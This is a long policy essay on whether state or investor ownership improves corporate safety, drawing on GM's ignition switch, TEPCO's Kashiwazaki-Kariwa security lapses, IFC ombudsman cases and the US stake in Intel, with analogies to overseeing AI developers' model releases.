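The first charge of leniency involved the Chevrolet Volt, an electric car. In 2011 a Volt caught fire about three weeks after NHTSA had crashed it in a test, and the agency didn't disclose the fire for months. Some House Republicans said that NHTSA had gone easy on GM for selfish reasons, which the agency denied. The Columbia Basin Herald editorial *Conflict of interest?* (2012) observed that people would suspect a conflict even if NHTSA had done its job properly, because the government still owned more than a quarter of GM.

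The ignition switch led to a more serious charge. In March 2014, Peter Flaherty, who ran a conservative watchdog group, asked Congress to examine whether public ownership had influenced the failure to act, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014). The best evidence on this is that NHTSA decided against an investigation both in 2007, when the government owned none of GM, and in 2010, when it owned most of it. Ownership therefore isn't needed to explain the second decision, but it could still have contributed, because by 2010 there were more crashes to explain.

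Official reviews point instead to weaknesses at NHTSA. Staff of a House committee concluded in 2014 that NHTSA's investigators hadn't understood how the airbags worked. The investigators didn't realise that moving the key could switch the airbags off, so they looked for other explanations. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised how NHTSA collected and analysed safety data in general. An agency with these problems could have missed the defect in any company's cars.

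There is little statistical evidence on whether NHTSA favoured GM under government ownership, and no well-known study has measured it. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) studied when NHTSA opens and closes investigations, and noted that some earlier research offered only anecdotes about how the agency decides.

A researcher could test this by comparing GM with Ford, which the government never owned. Suppose NHTSA investigated 2% of serious complaints about GM cars before 2009 and 1.4% while the Treasury was an owner, and that its rate for Ford fell from 2% to 1.8% over the same years. The general decline would account for 0.2 percentage points of GM's fall, and the other 0.4 might be favouritism.

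The result would be hard to trust, however. NHTSA opens few investigations, so a handful of cases could produce the whole difference by chance. GM also dropped several brands in 2009, and the news about Toyota encouraged drivers of all makes to complain. Above all, a lenient official may not ask GM a difficult question, and the data would not show this.

State ownership also makes fines less effective. If the Treasury had still owned 61% of GM when the company agreed to pay the Justice Department $900 million, about $550 million would in effect have moved from one public account to another. Private shareholders would have lost only the remaining $350 million.

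The New York Fed had foreseen this kind of conflict at AIG and given its votes to trustees, but nobody did the same at GM. The Treasury held the shares and NHTSA belonged to a different department, but both department heads answered to the same president, who had staked some of his reputation on GM's recovery. A government that owned part of an AI developer and also tested its models would have a similar conflict unless it gave either the votes or the testing to people the president couldn't dismiss.

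## Japan's state fund as majority owner of the nuclear operator TEPCO

Japan has kept ownership and safety regulation separate at Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A state-backed fund has held just over half of TEPCO's votes since July 2012. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission that began work that September, decides whether TEPCO's other reactors are safe to run.

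### One trillion yen for half the votes

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi and forced about 160,000 people to leave their homes, according to Eco-Business' *Tepco under state control as government gets shares for cash*. TEPCO had to compensate them, dismantle the reactors and buy fossil fuel to replace its nuclear power. Its net assets fell from ¥2.6 trillion at the end of 2010 to ¥527 billion in March 2012.

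The state set up the Nuclear Damage Liability Facilitation Fund in 2011 to help TEPCO pay compensation. In February 2012 the industry minister, Yukio Edano, told TEPCO and the fund that if they requested new capital, the government must receive votes in proportion to the money it provided, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. On July 31 the fund paid TEPCO ¥1 trillion, then about $12.8 billion, for two kinds of preferred stock. TEPCO's *Notice Regarding Issuance of Preferred Shares by Third Party Allotment* (2012) sets out their terms.

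| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the fund | ¥320 billion | ¥680 billion |
| Votes | 50.11% of the total | None |
| Can turn into | Class B or common shares | Class A or common shares |
| Fund's votes if all of Class B becomes Class A | 75.84% (both classes together) | |

With half the votes, the fund could choose the directors. With more than two-thirds, it could also change TEPCO's charter without any other shareholder's support. Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control* described the conversion right as a way to impose stronger control if TEPCO failed to push reforms. The fund needed the minister's approval for a revised business plan before it could go past two-thirds, so a politician had the final decision.

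All of TEPCO's directors were to resign in June 2012, and only a few would return. Outsiders would make up most of the new board. Kazuhiko Shimokobe, who had led the fund's steering committee, became chairman, and Naomi Hirose, a TEPCO insider, became president, according to World Nuclear News' *Utilities reject calls to abandon nuclear*. The fund also planned to send its own people to TEPCO as directors and executives.

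The share contract also required TEPCO to get the fund's consent before issuing shares, reorganising or filing for bankruptcy, and to consult it on the yearly budget. The fund received the same notice of each board meeting as the directors. TEPCO also had to report in writing any event likely to seriously harm its finances or business plan. None of these rights dealt specifically with reactor safety. If managers thought a safety problem was minor, they could leave it off the board's agenda and the fund would never hear of it.

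Hirose called the arrangement "temporary public control". The fund promised to reduce its votes to below half once it was confident of TEPCO's reform or TEPCO could sell bonds to the public again. TEPCO hoped to resume selling them in the second half of the 2010s. Edano expected state control to last a "considerably long period of time". The fund, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, still held more than 50% of TEPCO in January 2026, according to Japan Today's *Struggling TEPCO looks to expand alliances to secure growth capital*.

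### How repayment came to depend on two reactors

The state's financial interest in restarting TEPCO's reactors follows from a few figures, most of them in The Japan News' *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026).

1. The accident will cost about ¥23 trillion. TEPCO is to bear about ¥17 trillion of this, at ¥500 billion a year.
2. TEPCO can keep up those payments only if it makes enough profit. The fund also needs a profitable TEPCO to get a good price for its shares.
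3. Each reactor that TEPCO restarts at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its large plant on the Sea of Japan, should add about ¥100 billion a year to profit by saving fuel. Two reactors would therefore cover 40% of the yearly bill.
4. The government behind the fund also sets energy policy. In February 2025 it dropped its aim of minimising nuclear power and set a target of about 20% of supply by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*.

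The fund and TEPCO relied from the beginning on restarting reactors. Their 2012 plan forecast that TEPCO would go from an operating loss of ¥265 billion to a profit of ¥172 billion in a single year, partly because the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant would resume operations in fiscal 2013. That revenue depended on a safety decision by the NRA, a regulator that didn't exist when they wrote the plan. TEPCO didn't restart a reactor until January 2026.

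The state has reasonable arguments for wanting to restart the reactors. Japan met only 15.3% of its energy needs from its own sources in 2023, according to *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, a page from the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the government body that promotes nuclear power. Hiroya Masuda, an executive of the fund, said in 2026 that TEPCO's problems were growing more severe and that the company needed to become more valuable. The people who lost their homes also need TEPCO to stay solvent so that it can compensate them.

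A state that counted all the harm to outsiders might still choose to restart a reactor. If another accident would cost ¥23 trillion, the ¥100 billion a year from one reactor outweighs the risk unless the yearly chance of such an accident is above about 1 in 230. This calculation counts only money and leaves out much of what the evacuees lost, but it suggests that wanting a restart isn't reckless in itself. The conflict is sharper over smaller decisions, such as whether to keep a reactor idle for another year while TEPCO replaces old security equipment.

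### Broken intruder detectors and the 2021 ban

In December 2017 the NRA approved the designs of reactors 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and judged TEPCO fit to run them. TEPCO wrote seven general commitments into the plant's safety rules, including promises to put safety first and to finish the work at Fukushima. Unlike an AI developer's safety framework, these rules are subject to inspection by a regulator. The table shows who took the main steps after that.

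| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | An operator enters the control room with a colleague's ID card | TEPCO tells the NRA the next day |
| January–March 2021 | Failures of intruder detectors come to light | TEPCO reports them, and the NRA inspects the plant |
| April 2021 | Ban on moving nuclear fuel | The NRA |
| December 2023 | End of the ban | The NRA |
| November 2025 | Consent to a restart | The governor of Niigata, the prefecture around the plant |
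| January–February 2026 | Reactor 6 starts, stops and starts again | TEPCO, with the NRA's approval |
| November 2026 | Reactor 7 slips by more than a year | TEPCO, because a required anti-terror facility is late |

The operator with the borrowed card got past the guards and had the identification device re-registered. The public learned of this only four months later, when the press reported it.

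The NRA learned of the detector failures partly by accident. In January 2021 a contractor's worker damaged an intruder detector by mistake. While explaining the repairs to the NRA, TEPCO mentioned that detectors in 12 other places were broken, and a few days later it added three more. TEPCO believed its substitute measures covered the gaps, but the NRA found them inadequate in 10 of the 15 places, and in six of those the problem had lasted more than 30 days. The security guards had known the substitutes didn't work, according to World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart*, but the NRA wrote that the company "is not fully aware that these circumstances exist."

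In March 2021 the NRA gave the failures its worst rating, red, for the first time at any plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On April 14 it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so TEPCO couldn't load the fuel it needed to restart the reactors, which had been idle since 2012. TEPCO apologised and didn't contest the order. It said it had repaired all the faulty equipment by March 5 and had found no sign that anyone had broken in, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*.

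The ban would last until the NRA moved the plant back to its best inspection category, so TEPCO couldn't end it by waiting or paying a fine. In March 2023 inspectors still found six problems, and in May they decided to keep examining four of them. In June the commissioners questioned TEPCO's president and announced a broader review of whether the company was fit to run a nuclear plant, according to TEPCO's *保安規定第2条「原子力事業者としての基本姿勢」遵守のための取組状況について* (2023). They considered three things, including how well TEPCO had kept the seven commitments in its safety rules.

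The NRA ended the ban on December 27, 2023, after about two years and eight months, and found no reason to change its 2017 judgement of TEPCO, according to the industry association JAIF. The ban cost TEPCO about ¥530 billion in profit if both reactors would otherwise have run throughout, but the real cost was probably much lower because TEPCO didn't yet have local consent to restart them. Even so, the NRA was willing to delay income that another part of the state was counting on.

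### What the owner did about safety culture

After the NRA demanded an independent assessment, TEPCO appointed three outside experts, led by a former senior prosecutor, Toshihiko Itami. Their report, 核物質防護に関する独立検証委員会's *検証報告書* (2021), examined how the failures had happened.

They found that staff didn't regard one another as a possible threat. The NRA's summary, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の核物質防護に係る追加検査* (2024), describes this as a belief that there were no bad people at TEPCO. Some of those involved thought a practice was acceptable if the regulator hadn't objected to it, and some saw the security team as an obstacle to getting work done. TEPCO admitted in its analysis that its nuclear division had done no more about new security threats than the regulator asked.

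Auditors from TEPCO's head office had noted in a special audit that some security equipment took a long time to repair, but they didn't make this a formal finding. Regular audits didn't cover security at all. The board might have caught the problem if it had asked each year how long every detector had been out of service, and the fund's votes decided who sat on the board. The US Treasury was in a similar position at GM, where it had enough votes to demand similar information but never learned about the ignition switch defect.

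The fund had tried to change TEPCO's culture through what the 2012 plan called "consciousness reform", which meant a board made up mostly of outsiders, separate divisions with their own accounts, and pay that depended more on performance. These measures might make a company more open and efficient, but guards wouldn't learn from them to report a broken detector. Nine years later, the committee asked employees about five weaknesses that earlier scandals had revealed. For each weakness, only about 30% to 50% said it was gone by the time of the security failures. The committee accepted that TEPCO had improved somewhat, but not enough.

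Cost-cutting may have made matters worse. TEPCO cut costs by ¥8 trillion between fiscal 2012 and 2024 under government-approved plans, according to The Business Times' *Tepco targets US$20 billion in cost cuts spanning 10 years*. During those years, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa repeatedly renewed leases on ageing security equipment instead of replacing it, and changed its maintenance arrangements without assessing the effects. The committee doesn't attribute either decision to the cuts in its summary, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

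The committee's chronology lists what TEPCO and the regulator (the NRA) did at each stage but doesn't mention any action by the fund. The committee interviewed 29 people, all from TEPCO and its contractors. The fund may have pressed TEPCO in private, but the visible pressure to improve came from the regulator.

Private ownership might not have worked better. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power, which no state fund controls, had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka nuclear plant. There too, the regulator's investigation brought out the details. Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations that September, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. One comparison can't show whether state ownership makes nuclear plants safer, but it makes it hard to blame TEPCO's failures on the fund alone.

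### A danger that doesn't show in the accounts

Japan's state fund couldn't use TEPCO's accounts to check nuclear security, whereas the Reconstruction Finance Corporation could check most of its banks' promises in their accounts. A broken detector doesn't reduce profit, and leaving it unrepaired saves a little money.

The fund wouldn't have learned much by waiting to see whether the plant had an accident, either. Suppose the broken detectors had doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without one would have fallen only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

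Most of the harm from a nuclear accident would also fall on others rather than the fund. The fund paid ¥1 trillion for its shares, and an accident like the one in 2011 costs 23 times as much, so a fund that aims only to recover its investment has too little reason to pay for safety measures.

An AI developer's promise about a model that could help someone attack a power grid has the same features, and the developer could neglect it for years without any effect on its revenue. TEPCO's neglect ended when inspectors who could stop the business examined the equipment itself. The case shows how a company can come to neglect a safety promise and how a regulator can make the company keep it. It can't show whether the repairs prevented a disaster, because nobody is known to have exploited the gaps.

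### Local consent and the restart

TEPCO still needed the consent of Niigata prefecture, Kashiwazaki city and Kariwa village to restart the plant, according to The Star's *Japan lifts operational ban on world's biggest nuclear plant* (2023). Their residents would suffer most from an accident, while the plant's electricity goes to the Tokyo area. These local governments had no shares in TEPCO, but they could delay the restart by withholding consent.

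In return for Niigata Prefecture's consent to restart the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, the national government promised to pay the full cost of building evacuation routes, and TEPCO offered ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi approved the restart on November 21, 2025. The prefecture had also asked the national government to confirm seven points, and it received a progress report a year later. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but none of the 88 sites on the evacuation routes was finished, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告* (2026).

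The unfinished roads don't show bad faith, because roads take years to build. But the prefecture consented to the restart before it got the roads, which left it with as little leverage as an investor who has already paid the last tranche. It could have consented in stages, as sections of road opened. Each year of delay would then have cost TEPCO about ¥100 billion per reactor, and the national government would have had a strong reason to build faster.

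TEPCO postponed the restart by a day after discovering that a wrong setting had kept a control-rod alarm from sounding, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). Reactor 6 started on January 21, 2026, and ran for about five hours before another alarm went off and TEPCO shut it down. TEPCO identified the cause and restarted the reactor on February 9. It had waited almost 14 years to restart the reactor and still shut it down, although it had little choice with the regulator and the national press watching. An editorial in the Yomiuri Shimbun, a large newspaper, urged TEPCO to put safety first and also to set a clear timetable for commercial operation as soon as possible.

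In November 2026 TEPCO disclosed uneven concrete in parts of the anti-terror facility for reactors 6 and 7, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ* (2026). Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that this will delay the start of reactor 7 by more than a year. The business plan that the government approved in January had assumed a restart in fiscal 2029. By the plan's estimate, each year of delay will cost about ¥100 billion.

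TEPCO is looking for outside money and is considering a new company for its non-nuclear businesses in which outside investors could own more than half, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). To protect the electricity supply, the government might receive a golden share that would let it veto decisions such as asset sales. The nuclear plants would stay with the existing parent company, according to Al Bayan's *«تيبكو» اليابانية تفتح أنشطتها غير النووية أمام المستثمرين وحصة الأغلبية للخارج*. The same article reports that TEPCO says it has decided nothing about alliances.

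The magazine FACTA says in *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026) that the industry ministry is leading TEPCO's reconstruction, and it doubts that the new chairman, Keisuke Yokoo, has the track record for the job. It names five possible partners, including SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI. If outsiders take more than half of the profits from the other businesses, the parent company may need its reactors even more to pay the ¥500 billion a year.

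## The International Finance Corporation, an investor with its own safety standards

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) writes its own safety standards into its contracts, unlike Japan's state fund, which had the votes to choose TEPCO's directors but had no such standards. The IFC belongs to the World Bank Group, and more than 180 governments own it. It lends to private companies in developing countries and buys shares in them, on condition that they meet its environmental and social Performance Standards. People who think an IFC project has harmed them can complain to a separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO).

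### From assessment to complaint

The first of the eight Performance Standards requires a company to assess and manage its environmental and social risks. The others cover working conditions, pollution, the health and safety of nearby communities, land, wildlife, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. More than a hundred banks have adopted the Equator Principles, which draw on these standards to set rules for large projects.

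Suppose a cement company wants money from the IFC, and dust from its kiln blows over a village. The process would go roughly like this:

1. **Assessment.** IFC staff read the company's own studies, visit the kiln and compare what they find with the standards.
2. **Action plan.** The company agrees to fit new filters within a year.
3. **Contract.** The standards and the plan become covenants in the loan or share agreement.
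4. **Supervision.** The company reports regularly, and IFC staff visit if the risks are high.
5. **Remedies.** If the filters don't appear, the IFC normally presses the company to fix the problem. It can also withhold money it hasn't yet paid, and as a lender it can demand early repayment.
6. **Complaint.** If the dust continues, the villagers can go to CAO, which may mediate or investigate.

CAO investigates the IFC, not the cement company, to determine whether IFC staff followed the IFC's Sustainability Policy, which sets out how they must check and supervise clients. It can't order anyone to do anything. IFC managers respond to its findings with an action plan, the IFC's board approves the plan, and CAO monitors the results. CAO reported to the World Bank Group's president until 2021, when a new policy made it answerable to the board. That policy followed an external review with 136 recommendations,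 according to the IFC.

### Abuse at Bridge International Academies

Bridge was Africa's largest chain of low-cost private schools. The IFC invested $13.5 million in shares of Bridge's American parent company, NewGlobe Schools, in 2013 and 2016. The money was meant to help Bridge expand in Kenya and enter three more countries. Bridge had 211 Kenyan schools with about 57,000 pupils when the IFC first invested, according to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026).

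In April 2018 a Kenyan human rights group complained to CAO on behalf of parents and teachers. CAO's staff travelled to Kenya in February 2020 to investigate, and people in Nairobi told them that two Bridge teachers had sexually abused 15 children. CAO hadn't expected this from the complaint. That September its director general opened a separate case on child abuse without waiting for a complaint about it.

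CAO concluded in its October 2023 investigation report that the IFC had failed to address the risk of abuse, both before it invested in Bridge and while it supervised the company. The IFC knew of 23 incidents over the life of the investment, and all but one took place while it was supposed to be working with Bridge to prevent them.

The US Treasury probably never heard about GM's faulty ignition switch, but the IFC did hear about the abuse. Ajay Banga, the World Bank Group's president, told staff in March 2024 that the IFC had received reports early on, but "protocols were not followed, and children were hurt". A right to information therefore achieves little if nobody has to act on the information.

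The IFC largely agreed with CAO's findings. It acknowledged that it should have anticipated the risks to children and hadn't considered them adequately before investing or in its first years of supervision. It also said it had made significant improvements after CAO brought the abuse to its attention in 2020.

### What the shares allowed and what the exit cost

A loan to Bridge would have ended on its repayment date, but as a shareholder the IFC could have kept its stake until the survivors had received help. Shareholders can also get board seats. The IFC nominates directors at some companies and now trains them in child safeguarding. A director at a school company could ask at every meeting how many reports of abuse had come in and whether the accused teachers were still working. A lender can demand the same information, but it normally has no one at the meeting where the board decides how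 to respond.

Unlike a lender, a shareholder normally can't demand its money back after a breach. The IFC's shares also gave it a financial reason to want fast growth, since a bigger chain would probably be worth more.

The IFC sold its direct stake in NewGlobe on March 3, 2022, while CAO was still investigating. It kept an indirect interest through an education fund, Learn Capital III, until February 2024. In March 2024, the board approved a plan to help the survivors.

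CAO had recommended that the IFC work with Bridge on a claims process that would provide counselling, health care, legal help and, where appropriate, compensation. By then the IFC had given up most of its means of pressing the company, since it had no shares to vote and no further money to withhold. Bridge might have refused to pay even if the IFC had still been a shareholder. The IFC's plan instead committed the IFC to fund services for survivors in the Kenyan counties where Bridge had operated. Inclusive Development International's *Kenya* describes this as the first such plan in which the IFC promised to fund remedies directly, but criticises it for leaving out financial compensation.

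The help has come slowly. The IFC aimed to design the programme within six months and start it immediately afterwards. More than two years later, CAO found only a preliminary design, though the IFC had chosen two United Nations agencies to run the programme. Four former pupils who complained in 2023 began to receive interim support in March 2025. CAO rated that support "Not Effective", partly because the survivors received poor case management and too little guidance on getting economic help.

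CAO gave better ratings to some of the IFC's internal changes, such as its guidance on child safeguarding. The IFC also reviewed about 2,000 active investments for similar risks and drew up corrective plans where it found gaps. It didn't tell CAO which projects had gaps, so CAO couldn't judge whether the plans were good enough.

### The loan to the Tata Mundra power plant

In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of Tata Power, for a large coal-fired plant near Mundra in western India. The plant is about three kilometres from the Gulf of Kutch and uses seawater for cooling, according to CAO's *Audit Report C-I-R6-Y12-F160*. In June 2011, fishing communities complained to CAO about worsening water quality and falling fish stocks (CAO 2013).

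CAO completed its audit in August 2013. One of the main findings, listed in BankTrack's *CAO Audit of IFC Investment in Coastal Gujarat Power Limited, India* (2013), was that the IFC's review of the company's studies didn't match the risk to fishing people who live on the shore at Tragadi and Kotadi for part of each year. If the assessment overlooks seasonal residents, the action plan probably won't contain anything for them, and the IFC then has no specific promise to enforce.

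In its *Tata Mundra factsheet* (2014), the IFC welcomed the audit's "good practice suggestions" and defended the loan as part of a broader programme to meet India's demand for electricity. The IFC had agreed an action plan built largely around further studies. Sheahan and Landy (2015) conceded on the IFC's behalf, in *IFC Response to CGPL CAO Monitoring Report*, that the key studies were still unfinished. Counterview (2025) reports that the IFC never shared the promised studies with the people affected, and that residents of Tragadi filed a second complaint in 2016.

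The fishing communities had wanted something much stronger. One of their representatives said in 2013 that they would accept nothing short of the IFC withdrawing its money, according to Down To Earth's *IFC erred in funding Tata Mundra power project*. Withdrawal would have punished the company if it couldn't borrow elsewhere on similar terms. Otherwise, the plant would have kept running with a lender that might not have had a complaints office. The experience at Bridge suggests the communities could have had even less influence.

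CAO (2025) found that the IFC had carried out most of its commitments from 2013, but that these hadn't resolved the audit's findings about the complainants. CAO closed the case in September 2025, more than 14 years after the complaint. The Centre for Financial Accountability, which campaigns for the communities, says CAO confirmed that the harm was continuing when it closed the case.

The survivors at Bridge got a promise of directly funded help, while the fishing communities mostly got studies. This difference doesn't show that shares work better than loans. The IFC responded to the Bridge findings a decade after it responded to those on the power plant, when it was under more pressure to provide remedies. It could also argue that the plant's benefits outweighed some of its harms, but it could hardly dispute that child abuse was wrong.

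### Suing the IFC in Washington

Budha Ismail Jam and other residents sued the IFC in 2015 in Washington, where it is based. They argued that the IFC had negligently failed to make the plant comply with the environmental plan in the loan agreement. The agreement let the IFC withdraw its support if the company broke the plan.

The IFC claimed immunity under a 1945 law that gives international organisations the same protection from lawsuits as foreign governments. That protection was almost complete in 1945, but the United States has since allowed people to sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. The IFC argued that its own immunity had stayed as it was in 1945, and warned that lawsuits would interfere with development lending.

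In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 against the IFC. It held that the immunity of international organisations changes along with that of governments. The court reasoned that if an organisation needs more protection, its member states can write that into its charter.

The residents still didn't get a trial. The exception for commercial activity applies only if the conduct at the centre of the case has a sufficient connection to the United States. The residents pointed to decisions IFC staff made in Washington, but the lower courts decided the case was really about how a plant in India was built and run. In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

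An international lender that financed a California developer couldn't rely on that argument if the blackout happened in Ohio. The victims would still have to prove that the lender owed them a duty of care. If courts found such a duty because the lender had written safety terms into the contract, other lenders might leave those terms out. A law that protected lenders who enforced their standards in good faith would reduce that danger.

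### How often the standards work

Bridge and Tata Mundra went wrong, and CAO mostly hears about projects when somebody complains. The World Bank Group's Independent Evaluation Group looks at a broader sample. According to its *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2022*, 14 of the 808 IFC projects evaluated from 2012 to 2021 were highly successful and 69 were highly unsuccessful. A project could be highly successful only if its environmental and social effects were rated at least satisfactory.

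The IFC had made loans to five of the 14, bought shares in four, and done both with the other five. These numbers can't show which form of investment works better without the same breakdown for the other 794 projects. If the IFC had used loans alone in most of the 808, for example, five successes would be a poor result for loans.

Results were worse in difficult places. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* reports that in 2020–22, 27% of projects in Africa were rated mostly successful or better, as were 36% in countries eligible for the World Bank's help for the poorest and 11% in countries affected by conflict or weak government. The evaluators mainly blamed economic conditions, the pandemic, high business risks and poor management by clients.

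None of these percentages is a compliance rate. The Independent Evaluation Group explains that a project's overall rating also depends on its business performance, its wider economic value and its contribution to the private sector. A factory that met every Performance Standard and then went bankrupt could receive a poor rating. The IFC also rates its own projects before the evaluators check its work, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021*.

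An evaluator could measure compliance by visiting a random sample of clients and checking how many of the promises in its action plan each company had kept. To compare borrowers with companies in which the IFC owns shares, the evaluator would also need companies of similar size and risk, because the IFC may choose to buy shares in younger and riskier ones.

Checking is harder still when the IFC invests through banks and funds, which choose the final borrowers. The IFC has to rely on them to apply its standards to companies that its own staff may never visit. It invests nearly $40 billion this way, just under half of its portfolio, according to Devex's *IFC standards review is chance for more responsible global finance*.

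### New policies on leaving and repairing harm

Critics had accused the IFC of leaving projects after people complained and then claiming it had no leverage, according to Devex's *IFC's new 'responsible exit' policy*. In October 2024 the IFC published five principles for responsible exit. It promised to consider whether a project's benefits would last without the IFC, plan its exit to resolve outstanding environmental and social problems, and consider using its leverage to repair harm before it left (Devex's *Is IFC’s exit policy a milestone or missed opportunity?*).

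The principles apply only when the IFC chooses to leave. According to the IFC, they don't cover a client that repays its loan on schedule or early. In its replies to comments on a draft, the IFC acknowledged requests to cover these cases too. A borrower that dislikes the IFC's demands can therefore end them by refinancing with an ordinary bank. The model covenant's ban on early repayment after a failed test would prevent this.

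In April 2025 the board also approved a three-year trial of a policy on remedies. Its four parts are prevention, preparedness, access to remedy and contribution to remedial action. According to ResponsibleUs' *World Bank unveils new framework to prevent, address harm from development projects*, the IFC intends to concentrate on helping others provide remedies, because paying for them directly carries operational, legal and financial risks. The policy doesn't rule out direct payment, but Bridge may remain an exception.

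Bretton Woods Project's *Enabling remedy strategies for the effective implementation of IFC's interim Remedial Action* (2026) calls this the first such policy at a major development lender. Bank Information Center's *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* welcomes both policies but notes that the IFC had not yet shown how it would apply them.

### The board overrules its complaints office

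In June 2026 CAO published a report on the IFC's investments in Cambodian microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people with little money. The report followed a 2022 complaint on behalf of 18 borrowers. CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its own policy by failing to protect poor and vulnerable people. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026), CAO also found that lenders had accepted land in Indigenous territories as collateral without the communities' consent.

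The IFC's board declared that there had been no breach of policy. It approved a plan to help the borrowers use existing complaint procedures in Cambodia. The board also credited the IFC's clients there with reaching 1.7 million farmers and more than 400,000 very small businesses, and said an update of the IFC's standards would consider consumer protection (IFC).

Janine Ferretti, CAO's head, resigned the next day. Dooley (2026), in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, quotes more than 60 nonprofits and development experts who called the decision a dangerous precedent. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion piece by two critics, calls it unprecedented. The World Bank Group now plans to combine CAO with its other complaints bodies, according to Compass Newspaper's *Ibrahim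 James Pam takes acting helm at World Bank accountability office* (2026).

The board may have been right about Cambodia, since an investigator can misread a policy. But the same board approves the IFC's investments, so it had an incentive to find that the IFC had followed the rules. CAO could publish its findings and embarrass the board, which is more than most corporate safety committees can do, but it couldn't make them binding.

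### What a lender to AI developers could copy

Lenders and investors could fairly easily adopt written standards like the IFC's. An IFC client can't rewrite the Performance Standards, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework. If several lenders adopted the same standards for AI, a developer would also find it harder to avoid them by switching lenders. The standards would need precise tests. The IFC's standards covered community safety in general terms, and after the Bridge case, CAO recommended strengthening and clarifying what they require for children.

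A lender could also copy the IFC's separate complaints office, CAO, including its power to open cases itself and publish the results. CAO now gives separate ratings for whether the IFC took a promised step and whether the step worked. That distinction would be useful for AI, because a company might run every test it had promised and still miss the danger. To avoid a repeat of Cambodia, the loan contract could attach automatic penalties to the office's findings, as the model covenant does to an early release.

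The office would have to work much faster than CAO does, however.

| | Tata Mundra | Bridge | Cambodian microfinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFC's involvement | $450 million loan | $13.5 million in shares | Investments in lenders |
| CAO hears of the problem | June 2011 | February 2020 | 2022 |
| CAO's findings | August 2013 | October 2023 | June 2026 |
| IFC's response | An action plan built largely around studies | Accepts most findings and promises to fund services | Board rejects the finding of a breach |

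Even the fastest of these investigations took more than two years, and Harrow's managers want to release their model in three weeks. The IFC's system can still do some good after two years because many of the harms it deals with are ongoing. For example, a company can clean up its waste water, and a school can remove a teacher, but an attack on a power grid may be over within hours.

Complaints also depend on people knowing who harmed them. The fishing communities could see the power plant and count their catch. A family in a blackout wouldn't know that the attackers had used Harrow's model, and Harrow might not either. So the office would have to rely on the company's engineers and outside testers, who could report a failed test before the release.

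The IFC has refused to create a channel like this for its own projects. CAO suggested an anonymous way for staff, contractors and members of the public to report abuse in any company the IFC finances. The IFC replied that the World Bank Group's existing ethics office was enough, although that office doesn't investigate abuse within those companies. CAO noted that some people who worked on the Bridge investment hadn't felt comfortable reporting abuse to the company or to IFC managers. An engineer who owns shares in Harrow would probably be at least as reluctant to tell its managers that the new model should be delayed by six months.

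## US government stakes since 2025 and the proposals for AI developers

Since January 2025, the US government has acquired shares, or rights to shares, in dozens of companies. Its officials have negotiated the terms of each deal separately, whereas the IFC applies the same written standards to every company it finances. The government owns almost a tenth of the chip maker Intel but has very little say in how the company is run, while it has reportedly used its single share of U.S. Steel to keep a factory open.

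### A tenth of Intel

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take a stake in Intel. He said he had suggested 10% and Tan had agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The government paid for its Intel stake with money it had already promised the company, much of it under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Under Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay $5.7 billion of the CHIPS Act funding early and another $3.2 billion through Secure Enclave, a separate programme with its own conditions. In return it would receive 433.3 million shares at slightly over $20 each, below the market price. The deal also released Intel from most of its obligations under the earlier grant agreement,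 so the government got shares but gave up conditions on money it hadn't yet paid.

The Commerce Department's Intel shares have votes, but the department must vote for every candidate and proposal that Intel's board recommends. It may vote as it likes only on proposals that would breach the purchase agreement, make the agreement much harder for Intel to fulfill, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel (2025) described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

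If the government owned part of Harrow on these terms, it would have to vote for the directors who let the managers release the failed model. It would also have no right to see the test result.

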